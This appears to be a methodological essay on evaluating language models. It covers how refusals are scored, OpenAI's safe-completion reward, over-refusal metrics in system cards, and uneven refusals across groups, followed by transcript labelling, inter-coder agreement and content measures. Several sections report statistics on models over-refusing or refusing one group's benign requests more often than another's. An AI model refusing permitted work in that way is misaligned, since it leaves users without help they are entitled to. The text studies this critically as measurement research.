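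A refusal label can also depend on a judgement about content. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels an answer harmful if it gives usable help towards the harmful goal, even if it also contains warnings or refusal phrases. An answer without usable help counts as a refusal if it explicitly declines or effectively redirects the user to something safe. Any other answer, such as degenerate repetition, counts as neither, so the harmful and refusal rates need not add up to 100%. Under this scheme, model A's refusal rate could be from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of its unusable answers were safe redirections. At 70%, it would score better than model B on both measures, even though its behaviour was the same.

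Refusing some requests can itself do harm. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines replies to people who express suicidal thoughts, and labels the type of refusal separately from the risk in the reply. A referral to a helpline counts as a form of refusal, called deferral, only if it replaces a substantive reply. The risk measure has 29 yes-or-no items, including four on inattention and six on bias and stigma. A curt refusal contains no dangerous information but could still fail on inattention, and an evaluator who treated every refusal as safe would miss that failure.

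### OpenAI's move to safe-completions

In August 2025 OpenAI changed its safety training along similar lines. Its earlier method taught models to decide, from the user's apparent intent, whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, responded to two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks. It refused the one that sounded more malicious and answered the other in full. The information was equally usable whichever request produced it, though each decision may look reasonable given the wording of the request.

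The replacement, safe-completion training, judges the output. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

Here s is how well the output complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and h is how helpful it is. A response can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives. Some invented scores show how the formula works:

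| Response to a risky request | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with a mild policy violation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first three rows show what OpenAI wanted. A bare refusal earns little and a dangerous answer earns nothing, so the model does best by being useful within the rules. The fourth row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since a very helpful answer with a mild violation can outscore a fully compliant one. How often this happens in training depends on how steeply the grader marks down mild violations.

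OpenAI changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The policy kept one rule about acts. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse, even if the requested information is general enough to be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. The controlled one used two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways too. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with an unclear purpose) and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safety improved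 on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the others. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers to prompts about illicit behaviour as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the other version 30% of the time.

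The controlled comparison is the better evidence about the method. It shows modest safety gains, but the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

The helpfulness result partly follows from the scale, which gives a hard refusal the lowest score, 1 out of 4. A model that properly refuses a malicious request in one sentence therefore scores lower than one that adds some safety education, even though the addition may not benefit anyone when the user wanted to hurt somebody. The reviewers' preferences are more persuasive here because the reviewers compared answers directly, without using the scale.

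On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were severe, meaning they carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These are shares of unsafe answers only, and such a share can fall while the number of severe answers rises. If one model gave 100 unsafe answers, 40 of them severe, and another gave 300, 45 of them severe, the second model's share would be lower (15% against 40%) even though it gave more severe answers. Here the number fell along with the share, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3 on these prompts.

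A model can keep refusing and still give better answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal boundary but shapes what the model says when it declines, so that users get an explanation and constructive alternatives. This could suit a developer who has promised that a model will never discuss a certain subject, since that promise concerns an act.

### What later system cards measure

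Developers now usually report a content measure for harmful requests and a separate measure of unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives one reason: "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". The main safety metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would score well on safety but badly on helpfulness.

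The Astra card also uses larger units where the harm requires them. Some of its self-harm and violence tests use conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. In others, the model can act through software, and OpenAI scores its actions as well as its final reply.

OpenAI still reports refusal rates. In a separate account of Astra's development, it said the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of adversarial cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes a related measure as the share of attacks in which the model "successfully refused to provide unsafe assistance". That phrase could include safe partial answers or mean only outright refusals, the same ambiguity that raised model A's figure from 40% to 70%.

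Anthropic's system cards show why one number is not enough. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. If Anthropic had published only one of these three results for Mythos 5.1, readers could have formed a good, bad or neutral view of the model, depending on which result they saw.

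### Refusals that fall unevenly

Judging only the output creates a different problem for the claim that a model serves all groups equally, because a model can serve a group badly by refusing its questions. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused any. On prompts about social situations, such as renting someone a room, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On prompts about what action to take, such as whether to help with housing, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

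Bias audits often delete refusals before scoring the remaining text, which removes this disparity from the data. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and found that none of the seven scoring tools they tested identified the disparity, and that some scores moved in the wrong direction. One tool counts words from a list of biased terms, and a polite refusal contains almost none of them. Adding the refusals on social situations lowered the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores from 2.16 to 1.95, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated. With Llama as a judge model, meaning a language model used to score model output, the ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03. A second word list, HurtLex, seemed to register the refusals, but only because it contains the word "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

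A judge model that was better at spotting bias would not fix this. In ten cases the Llama judge did label a refusal as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals of prompts about Americans, since it read one response at a time and could not compare refusal rates between groups. The disparity is a difference between two sets of responses, so the unit of measurement has to be the comparison. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers.

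The act-level measurement in such an audit can also be wrong. Before a correction, the refusal filter missed 20 of Llama's refusals of prompts about North Koreans because "can't" was written with a curly apostrophe. With that error, the ratio of refusal rates on the second set of prompts would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. The evidence of uneven refusal comes from one small model and two nationalities, so we can infer little from it about how common the problem is, but the argument about units doesn't depend on that.

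### Using words and mentioning them

Suppose a user shows a model a post saying that migrants are all thieves and asks for help replying. The model writes, "The claim that 'migrants are all thieves' is false, and here is what the crime figures show." A content measure that searches for abusive phrases would flag the reply. An act label would record that the model rebutted the abuse, which is what the user needed. In philosophers' terms, the model mentioned the abusive phrase but did not use it.

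Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models could distinguish use from mention. They paired hateful or false posts with replies that people had written to rebut them. GPT-4, the best model they tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to classify the replies themselves, it misclassified 8.9% of the replies to hate as hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. These classification errors were more common where GPT-4 had also confused use with mention (15.8% against 4.5%).

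In the misinformation set, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that did not, although quotation marks might be expected to help. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is more severe.

Explaining the distinction to GPT-4, with examples and an instruction to reason step by step, cut false alarms to 1.6% for hate and 4.2% for misinformation. GPT-4 also caught slightly less real hate speech, 77.6% instead of 80%.

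Newer models have similar trouble. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge separately whether a text contains offensive wording, whether its author means harm, and whether it gives guidance that someone could act on. The wording criterion excluded mild, joking or quoted language, but the models often flagged it anyway. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that broke the wording criterion but was right about only 63% of comments overall, because it also flagged many that didn't break it. It caught only a third of the comments whose authors meant harm. The reference labels came from GPT-4.1, whose scores Zhang and colleagues converted into verdicts using fixed thresholds. Some of the errors may therefore be disagreements between models, although human annotators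 largely agreed with the labels on a sample.

Their formulas also show when quotation should matter. The rule for harmful intent has a term for how far the author distances themselves from the words by quoting, criticising or reporting them. The rule for actionable guidance has no such term, which is sensible because quoting changes who is asserting something but does not make instructions less usable. A reply that quotes an insult to rebut it insults nobody, but one that quotes a working recipe for poison to condemn it has still supplied the recipe. An evaluator should therefore take quotation into account when the claim is that the model doesn't abuse anyone, and ignore it when the claim is that the model gives no dangerous help.

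Slurs are a harder case because, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, people disagree about whether it is acceptable even to mention some of them. If the words themselves cause the harm, the wording criterion is the right one, and a rebuttal that repeats a slur should fail.

For quoted material, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes recording who is being quoted, how far the model commits itself to the quotation, whether it may reproduce the words, and what the user asked it to do with them, such as classify, translate or follow them. An evaluator could then score the same reply for either claim without relabelling it.

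### Forced choices and open answers

Many studies of political bias give models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must pick one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The result measures the model's stance, which is content. But the format also restricts the model's acts, because the model cannot decline, hedge or set out both sides.

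Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test had pushed them to choose an answer. Without that pressure, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models argued both sides in 63 and refused outright in only 6. The instruction to choose had therefore hidden these models' usual response to a political question, which was to discuss it without taking a side.

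They then dropped the multiple-choice format and asked two models to give an opinion on each proposition in a format such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way. The prompts still required a clear stance, so the results show that the format alone can reverse a stance, but not how often the models would have stayed neutral without that requirement.

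About two-thirds of the switches on economic questions moved the models to the right, but this may reflect the test more than the models' politics. A switch from agreeing to disagreeing moves a model to the right only if the test counts agreement as left-wing, so the direction depends on how the propositions are worded. A habit of agreeing with whatever a multiple-choice item states could produce the whole pattern. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence of this habit in language models, so it tests them with both multiple-choice questions and open text.

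Response format still matters in more recent work. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave a model unfinished sentences to complete freely and found that the model tended to list several perspectives. The paper suggests that the left-wing lean reported by many earlier studies may be an artefact of forced choice. This is plausible, but a lean that appears only when the model is forced to choose is still a fact about the model, and it would matter in any product that requires such a choice.

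The ranking of models can change as well. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model had the highest bias score of the models tested when it chose from fixed answers to ambiguous questions (16.4%), and the lowest when it answered freely (1.4%). Part of the drop may come from the judge model, which sometimes marked free answers as "unknown" too cautiously.

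*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of a forced-choice questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, on the grounds that the study needed millions of responses and longer open answers would have been impractical to generate. It also cites a finding that models lean in the same direction on a range of political tests, which is useful evidence against the lean coming from the wording of one questionnaire. But if those tests all force a choice, their agreement can't rule out that forcing a choice distorts the results.

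The evaluator should choose the format based on the claim. If an app asks a model to pick one option for each user, the harm or benefit comes from the option it picks, so a forced choice is a realistic test. If people will ask the model to explain a tax proposal, the evaluator should collect explanations and allow "presents both sides" as a result. To test a claim that the model is even-handed, the evaluator has to compare how it treats proposals from opposing sides.

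Models do not express a fixed political position in open text either. Röttger and colleagues found that small changes to the writing task could turn agreement into disagreement on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured political neutrality in open text and found that the language of the prompt accounted for five times as much of the structured variation as the choice of model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and concluded that one pass through a political questionnaire is not enough, because wording, language and answer format can all change the result.

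Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims about a model's opinions instead of global ones. "The model is left-wing" is a global claim. A local claim would be "When asked in English to write blog posts about these 62 propositions, the model took the left-wing side more often than the right-wing side."

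## Dividing transcripts and labelling acts

To measure behaviour at the act level, an evaluator has to convert transcripts into labels. This takes six steps: cut the transcripts into segments, choose a set of labels, write rules for the hard cases, have two people label the same sample, measure how well they agree, and label the rest. A careless choice at any step can make a model's behaviour look more or less varied than it is.

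### Cutting the transcript

Suppose a model gives ten replies, each with nine sentences of information followed by one question. The share of its behaviour labelled as asking depends on how the replies are divided into segments.

| Segment | Labels recorded | Share that are "asks" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | 90 informs, 10 asks | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| Each reply, with every act in it | 10 informs, 10 asks | 50% | 1 bit |
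| Each reply, with its main act only | 10 informs | 0% | 0 bits |

The second row is the maximum for two labels and the third is the minimum, yet the replies are the same.

Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, combined the first two methods. They used software to split online comments into sentences and a language model to label each sentence, then gave the whole comment every label that appeared in it. A comment with one thank-you and ten insults therefore counts once as thanking and once as insulting. In their study of English learners, He and colleagues labelled whole turns and gave each at most two labels. If the chatbot agreed with a learner, corrected an error and asked a new question, one of the three acts went unrecorded.

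To find out whether a model asks before it advises, an evaluator needs to label every act in each reply. Labelling each sentence is better for measuring how much of the text is advice. The log already separates tool calls, so the evaluator doesn't need to divide them.

### Choosing the labels

A label set can hide variety or create it. Take 100 acts, 96 labelled "speak" and 4 labelled "other", which is close to GPT-4o-mini's 95.7% speaking in the White Room. The entropy is

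0.96 × log₂(1/0.96) + 0.04 × log₂(1/0.04) ≈ 0.24 bits

Suppose a coder splits "speak" into asking, proposing, agreeing and informing, and finds 24 of each. The entropy rises to about 2.16 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five labels. Splitting a label adds that label's share multiplied by the entropy among its new sublabels, here 0.96 × 2 = 1.92 bits.

Splitting can also test whether the monotony is real. If all 96 acts had been questions, the new labels would have left the entropy at 0.24 bits.

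Finer labels only help if coders can apply them consistently. Suppose a model only states facts, and the label set includes both "claims" and "asserts". A coder who can't tell the two apart and uses each half the time will record 1 bit of diversity, all of it from inconsistent labelling. An evaluator comparing two models should also settle the list of labels before counting and use it for both, or the comparison may only reflect how the labels were split.

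### Writing decision rules

Even a good list leaves cases that fit two labels or none. Counselling researchers have written some of the most careful rules for these cases. In motivational interviewing, a therapist draws out a client's own reasons for changing, largely by asking open questions and reflecting back what the client has said. Researchers check whether therapists follow the method with a coding manual, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) sets out several of its rules:

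- An utterance that affirms a client's strengths is often also a complex reflection, one that adds meaning to what the client said. The coder then records only the affirmation.
- Agreeing with clients or cheering them on does not count as affirming unless the therapist links it to something specific about them.
- Greetings and remarks about the session's structure get no code.

Leaving some utterances uncoded affects every percentage calculated afterwards, because those utterances drop out of the total. If a therapist makes two complex reflections and says "mm-hm" fifty times, 100% of her reflections are complex.

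A labelling scheme also needs a rule for sarcasm. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie told their labelling model to record the act that listeners would probably perceive, so a comment beginning "Yeah, you're right" in a heated exchange can count as disagreeing and criticising. A coder who went by the literal wording would have recorded agreement.

### Labelling a sample twice

The usual test of labels and rules is whether two people, working separately, apply them in the same way. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

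κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Two coders label 100 invented replies:

| | Coder B: asks | Coder B: informs |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: asks | 40 | 10 |
| Coder A: informs | 10 | 40 |

The coders agree on 80 of the 100 replies, so p₀ = 0.8. Each labels half the replies "asks", so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

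Rare labels can produce a low kappa even when coders nearly always agree. Suppose each of two coders labels 96 of 100 acts "speak" and the rest "other". They agree on "speak" 93 times and on "other" once, and differ on six acts. Their agreement is 94%, but chance would give about 92%, so kappa is only 0.22. The low kappa reflects their disagreement about which acts are "other", which makes that label too unreliable to support a finding.

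Evaluators should therefore report kappa for each label, as He and colleagues did. Their values ranged from 0.25 to 0.88. The lowest was for disagreement, which made up only 64 of the 6,957 acts in the final data and which the coders found hard to tell from an ordinary negative answer. Learners disagreed after a chatbot's question in 16 high-progress sessions and 5 low-progress ones. He and colleagues suggested that this difference might reflect greater engagement, but it was not significant after correction (p = 0.079), and the label's low kappa weakens the suggestion further. The sequence behind their main result, found in 28 of 35 high-progress sessions and 15 of 35 low-progress ones, is better supported because it involves prompting, which was not among the three labels that scored below 0.60.

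The first author reviewed every turn on which the two coders disagreed and decided the final label. The published labels may be better than the kappas suggest, but on the disputed turns they depend heavily on one person's judgement.

A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare act to test its label. To avoid this, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, included 15 deliberately bad sessions among the 100 that both coders labelled. In those sessions, a model played a bossy, lecturing therapist so that acts such as confrontation would occur. Agreement was good to excellent except on rarer codes, such as seeking the client's collaboration.

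### What finer labels cost

Yuan, De Kock and Leckie wanted to predict when online discussions would turn hostile, and thought that speech acts might carry over between websites better than vocabulary does. They listed 50 speech-act verbs plus "other" and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, label comments from Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub. One of the researchers labelled 85 sentences by hand. Agreement with the model was 0.53 over the 51 labels and 0.88 once the labels were merged into five: assertive, directive, commissive, expressive and other.

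Kappa rises after merging because disagreements within a category no longer count. For example, the list separates claiming something that one can't prove from asserting an opinion forcefully, and two readers could easily disagree about which label fits. Both acts are assertive, so the readers would agree once the labels are merged.

Merging labels into five broad ones also loses a great deal of useful information. Promising, threatening and refusing are all commissive, because each concerns what the speaker will or won't do, so an evaluator who used only the five reliable labels could not count refusals. It is better to label finely, merge only the labels that coders confuse and the claim doesn't need, and report kappa for the labels that appear in the results. Starting with fine labels, which are easy to merge, avoids having to go back to the transcripts to split a broad one.

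The 0.53 is uncertain. The 85 sentences average fewer than two per label, too few to show which labels work. The figure also measures agreement between a model and one researcher, who used the model's instructions as a guide. Two people who had never seen those instructions might have agreed less.

When Yuan, De Kock and Leckie merged the 51 act labels into 18 and trained on 300 conversations, their forecasting system ranked conversations by risk about as well as before. On new conversations from the same website, its ranking score changed by at most 0.56 points out of 100. They suggest that errors in the model's labels may have kept the system from learning from the finer distinctions.

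### Labelling the rest

People can label everything if the data set is small. He et al. say that the effort of hand-coding limited how many learners they could study. Larger projects usually use a language model to do the labelling. The evaluator then has to check the model's labels against human ones, because good agreement between two people doesn't show whether the model would agree with them.

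The check matters most for rare acts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are refusals, and a labelling model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. It will label 65 replies as refusals (16 correctly and 49 wrongly), more than three times the true number. Errors like these can also reverse the ranking of two models if one has a style that triggers more false alarms.

### Labelling whole runs

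An evaluator can also give one label to an entire run. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could save notes to a memory and message a human operator, who answered their messages. Szeider ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
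|---|---|---|
| Systematic production: the agent sets itself a project and carries it out | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Methodological self-inquiry: it runs experiments on its own behaviour | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Recursive conceptualisation: it philosophises about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

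Three models each showed a single pattern across all their runs, and only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. The patterns have an entropy of 1.54 bits across the 18 runs, and knowing the model removes 0.97 bits of it. That figure overstates the link between model and pattern, because chance alone would produce about 0.40 bits with so few runs, by the same rough formula used for the White Room scores. Still, the models seem to have differed in which patterns they tended to show.

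These labels mix acts with content. GPT-5 averaged 34.7 memory operations per run and Opus 4.1 averaged 38.7, so a count of memory operations would make them look alike. They differed in what they wrote about and in how often they messaged the operator (2.3 times per run for GPT-5, 7.7 for Opus). A single label also leaves out whatever else happened in a run. Szeider labelled one Grok run systematic production because the agent built a framework for simulating emotions, but noted that the work had philosophical undertones.

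Agreement differed sharply between the patterns. When six models later sorted the transcripts themselves, they matched the original label 97.6% of the time for systematic production (41 of 42 judgements), 85.7% for recursive conceptualisation (36 of 42) and 45.8% for methodological self-inquiry (11 of 24). They could tell whether an agent was building something or studying itself, but they often mistook methodological self-inquiry for recursive conceptualisation, the other form of self-study. Overall agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. That figure obscures the result for methodological self-inquiry, which was little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

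Raters agreed poorly when they used a scale. The same six models rated how much conscious experience each run displayed, from 1 to 10, and their scores for a single run could range from 1 to 9. Szeider (2026), in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, reports a correlation between raters of 0.23 and calls it very low.

Short sequences of acts are a compromise between single acts and whole runs. In a pilot with six English learners, He and colleagues found that those who progressed most often answered the chatbot's question and then asked one of their own. Those who progressed least sometimes responded with a question without answering first, apparently because they had not understood the chatbot's question. Both kinds of question are labelled "asks", and only the preceding act distinguishes them.

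### Therapist acts and overall impressions

Labelled acts may still mislead about quality. In a true reversal, a count of acts would favour one of two therapists, and an overall judgement of the same transcripts would favour the other. Studies of language models as counsellors are a good place to look for a reversal, because the field has long used both kinds of measure.

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all now long superseded, in the role of therapist. Its framework, BOLT, used a classifier to sort the models' utterances into 13 kinds of act, and the results were compared with 259 human sessions that earlier researchers had rated as high or low quality. GPT-4 offered problem-solving 31.9 percentage points more often than the average human therapist,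 and 27.3 points more often than therapists in the low-quality sessions. When clients shared negative emotions, it was 18.1 points more likely than the average therapist to respond with problem-solving. But all four models also reflected on clients' needs and strengths more than therapists in even the high-quality sessions.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resembled low-quality therapists. Their summary table is more mixed. Averaged over how often acts occurred, in what order and in response to what, three of the four models had more desirable results than undesirable ones. For GPT-4 the split was 33.7% to 32.1%, with the rest uncertain. The classifier was also fairly weak, with a macro-F1 of 57.7%. (Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false labels and gives every label equal weight. Random guessing scored 14.1%.)

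The study shows a difference in acts but cannot show a reversal, because only the human sessions had overall quality ratings. Giving a lot of advice may distinguish poor human therapists from good ones without being what makes their therapy poor. Chiu and colleagues say they measured what the models did and when, not how skilfully they did it.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that therapists rated ChatGPT's answers above human therapists' answers on all six dimensions, including clarity and professional acceptability. Combining this result with the act-level results would not establish the reversal, because the two studies used different models and transcripts. Both could be right even if acts and impressions agreed on every transcript.

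*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) describes how act-level and content-level measurements might disagree when a counselling dialogue seems empathic but moves to advice too early. This is plausible, but the study used overall ratings and did not count acts, so it could not check whether this disagreement had occurred.

Sometimes the two measures agree. *StoryMI* (2026) generated therapy dialogues with several models and found that 91.8% of the Llama model's questions and 95.2% of Phi's were open, compared with 6.9% of GPT's and 11.7% of OpenChat's. Human experts also gave Llama and Phi the highest empathy scores, 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5. With so few models, something else about Llama and Phi could explain their higher scores.

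The best test so far is the benchmark by Jha and colleagues, who coded acts and gave overall scores on the same transcripts. On 96 practice transcripts, a psychiatrist who had taken time to write the best replies she could produced the most acts of affirming, supporting autonomy and seeking collaboration, while the models produced more reflections and questions. The ranking therefore depends on which acts are counted, but this doesn't show that act counts and overall scores rank them differently. Two other psychiatrists then tried to identify which of these transcripts came from a model. They were right 56% of the time, compared with the 67% they would have scored by answering "model" every time. The acts differed while the psychiatrists' impressions barely did, but this doesn't show a reversed ranking either, and sounding human is not the same as being a good therapist.

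On 34 transcripts of real sessions, complex reflections made up 96% of the models' reflections and 39% of the psychiatrist's, which put the psychiatrist just below the manual's 40% threshold for fair competence. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7. The ranking isn't an overall impression independent of the act counts, because two of the four competence measures in it were ratios of acts.

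Jha and colleagues warn that the models' lead may be an artefact of the coding. Saying "yeah" can help a client more than a complex reflection would, but only the reflection receives a code and counts towards competence. In one session, a patient explains that he neither smoked nor drank until he graduated and was more interested in sports. The psychiatrist says "Okay." Gemini's reply credits the patient with a conscious choice to take a different direction from his alcoholic father. That reply scores well under the manual, but the patient never heard it, because Jha and colleagues replaced only the therapist's words and kept the patients' fixed. Every patient was therefore answering a psychiatrist whose typical reply was seven words long.

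## Measuring what the text says

A coder can label a therapist's reply as a reflection without checking that it reflects anything the patient said. Checking that requires measuring content, which evaluators mostly do with word and topic counts, embeddings, claim extraction or judge-model scores. On any of these measures, a change in length or style can look like a change in content, and none can show by itself that a model responds to the person it is talking to.

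### Four instruments

Suppose a model tells one tenant "The stain was there when you moved in", a second "The stain was not there when you moved in", and a third "That mark predates your tenancy". The first and third sentences make the same claim, and the second contradicts them.

Counting words gets this backwards, because the first sentence shares all eight of its words with the second and none with the third. Counts are better at detecting topics with a distinctive vocabulary, but the word list needs care. Jeong's Model Temperament Index measures sociality partly by giving a model the same request with and without an emotional context. Both versions ask for ways to shorten a project, but one first says that "the team is exhausted and morale is low". A script then counts words such as "team", "morale" and "support" and divides by the length of the answer. A model that repeats the prompt's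 wording will therefore look more caring. Dividing by length also means that a sentence of sympathy counts for half as much if extra practical advice makes the answer twice as long, while a raw count would favour any model that writes more.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

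cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. But they would probably put all three sentences about the stain close together because the sentences share a topic, even though they don't all make the same claim. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar problem in a model's answers to questions about contested values. After training, the answers were 78% less varied by embedding distance, yet a classifier that checks pairs of answers for contradiction still found more contradiction than agreement. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

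Diversity scores based on embeddings can also be higher for worse output. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared programs written by three Llama models. The model whose programs worked least often produced the most varied programs, as measured by embedding distance.

Claim extraction splits a reply into separate statements and compares each with a source, a checklist or another reply. Of the four methods, it is the best at detecting negation. It misses questions, tone and emphasis, and its results depend on how the evaluator splits compound sentences. Length also affects the score. An answer with nine true claims out of ten scores higher than one with three out of three if the evaluator counts true claims, but lower if the evaluator reports the share that are true.

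A judge model can score almost anything an evaluator can describe, including relevance and stance, but it is harder to know what affects the scores. When Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge how similar programs were, the diversity scores mostly followed temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and did not seem to reflect quality. Judge models may also score longer or more polished answers higher. An evaluator can test any of the four instruments for effects of length or style by writing the same content in short and long versions, or plain and formal ones, and checking whether the score changes.

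### Shuffling the partners

To measure content responsiveness, an evaluator needs an instrument and must also check whether each reply fits the message it answers better than it fits messages from other people. The White Room experiment did not include this check.

The evaluator first gathers conversations with the same topic, turn number and persona. Someone who doesn't know the true pairs then scores how well every reply fits every message. In this invented example, four tenants have each sent a second message about a withheld deposit, and the scores run from 0 to 1:

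| | Message about a stain | Message about a broken blind | Message about a lost key | Message about an unpaid bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the stain | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reply to the blind | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reply to the key | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.5 |
| Reply to the bill | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.7** |

The real pairs, in bold, average 0.75 and the mismatched pairs average 0.45, so the gap is 0.30. There are 24 ways to match four replies with four messages, and the real matching has the highest total. If the replies were unrelated to the individual messages, the real matching would come out highest by chance about once in 24 times (p ≈ 0.04). With more conversations, the evaluator can compare the real matching with several thousand random ones.

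Shuffling also solves much of the problem with length and style. Every message and every reply appears once in each matching, so writing long replies that fit every message fairly well does not raise a model's score.

Holding the topic fixed matters because a second model might give every tenant the same speech about deposit law. If the speech fits the four messages at 0.45 on average, its gap is correctly zero. But if the evaluator had shuffled in messages about train tickets, which fit the speech at only 0.1, the gap would be 0.35 and the model would wrongly look responsive. Turn number matters because opening messages and opening replies both tend to contain greetings. Persona matters because a model playing a merchant will talk about prices, and so will many people who approach a merchant.

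An evaluator can hold too much fixed when comparing messages. If a tenant stops asking about deposits and starts asking about repairs, a model that follows is responding to the tenant. An evaluator who compares only messages about repairs will give the model no credit for that change. The topic to hold fixed is the one set at the start of the conversation.

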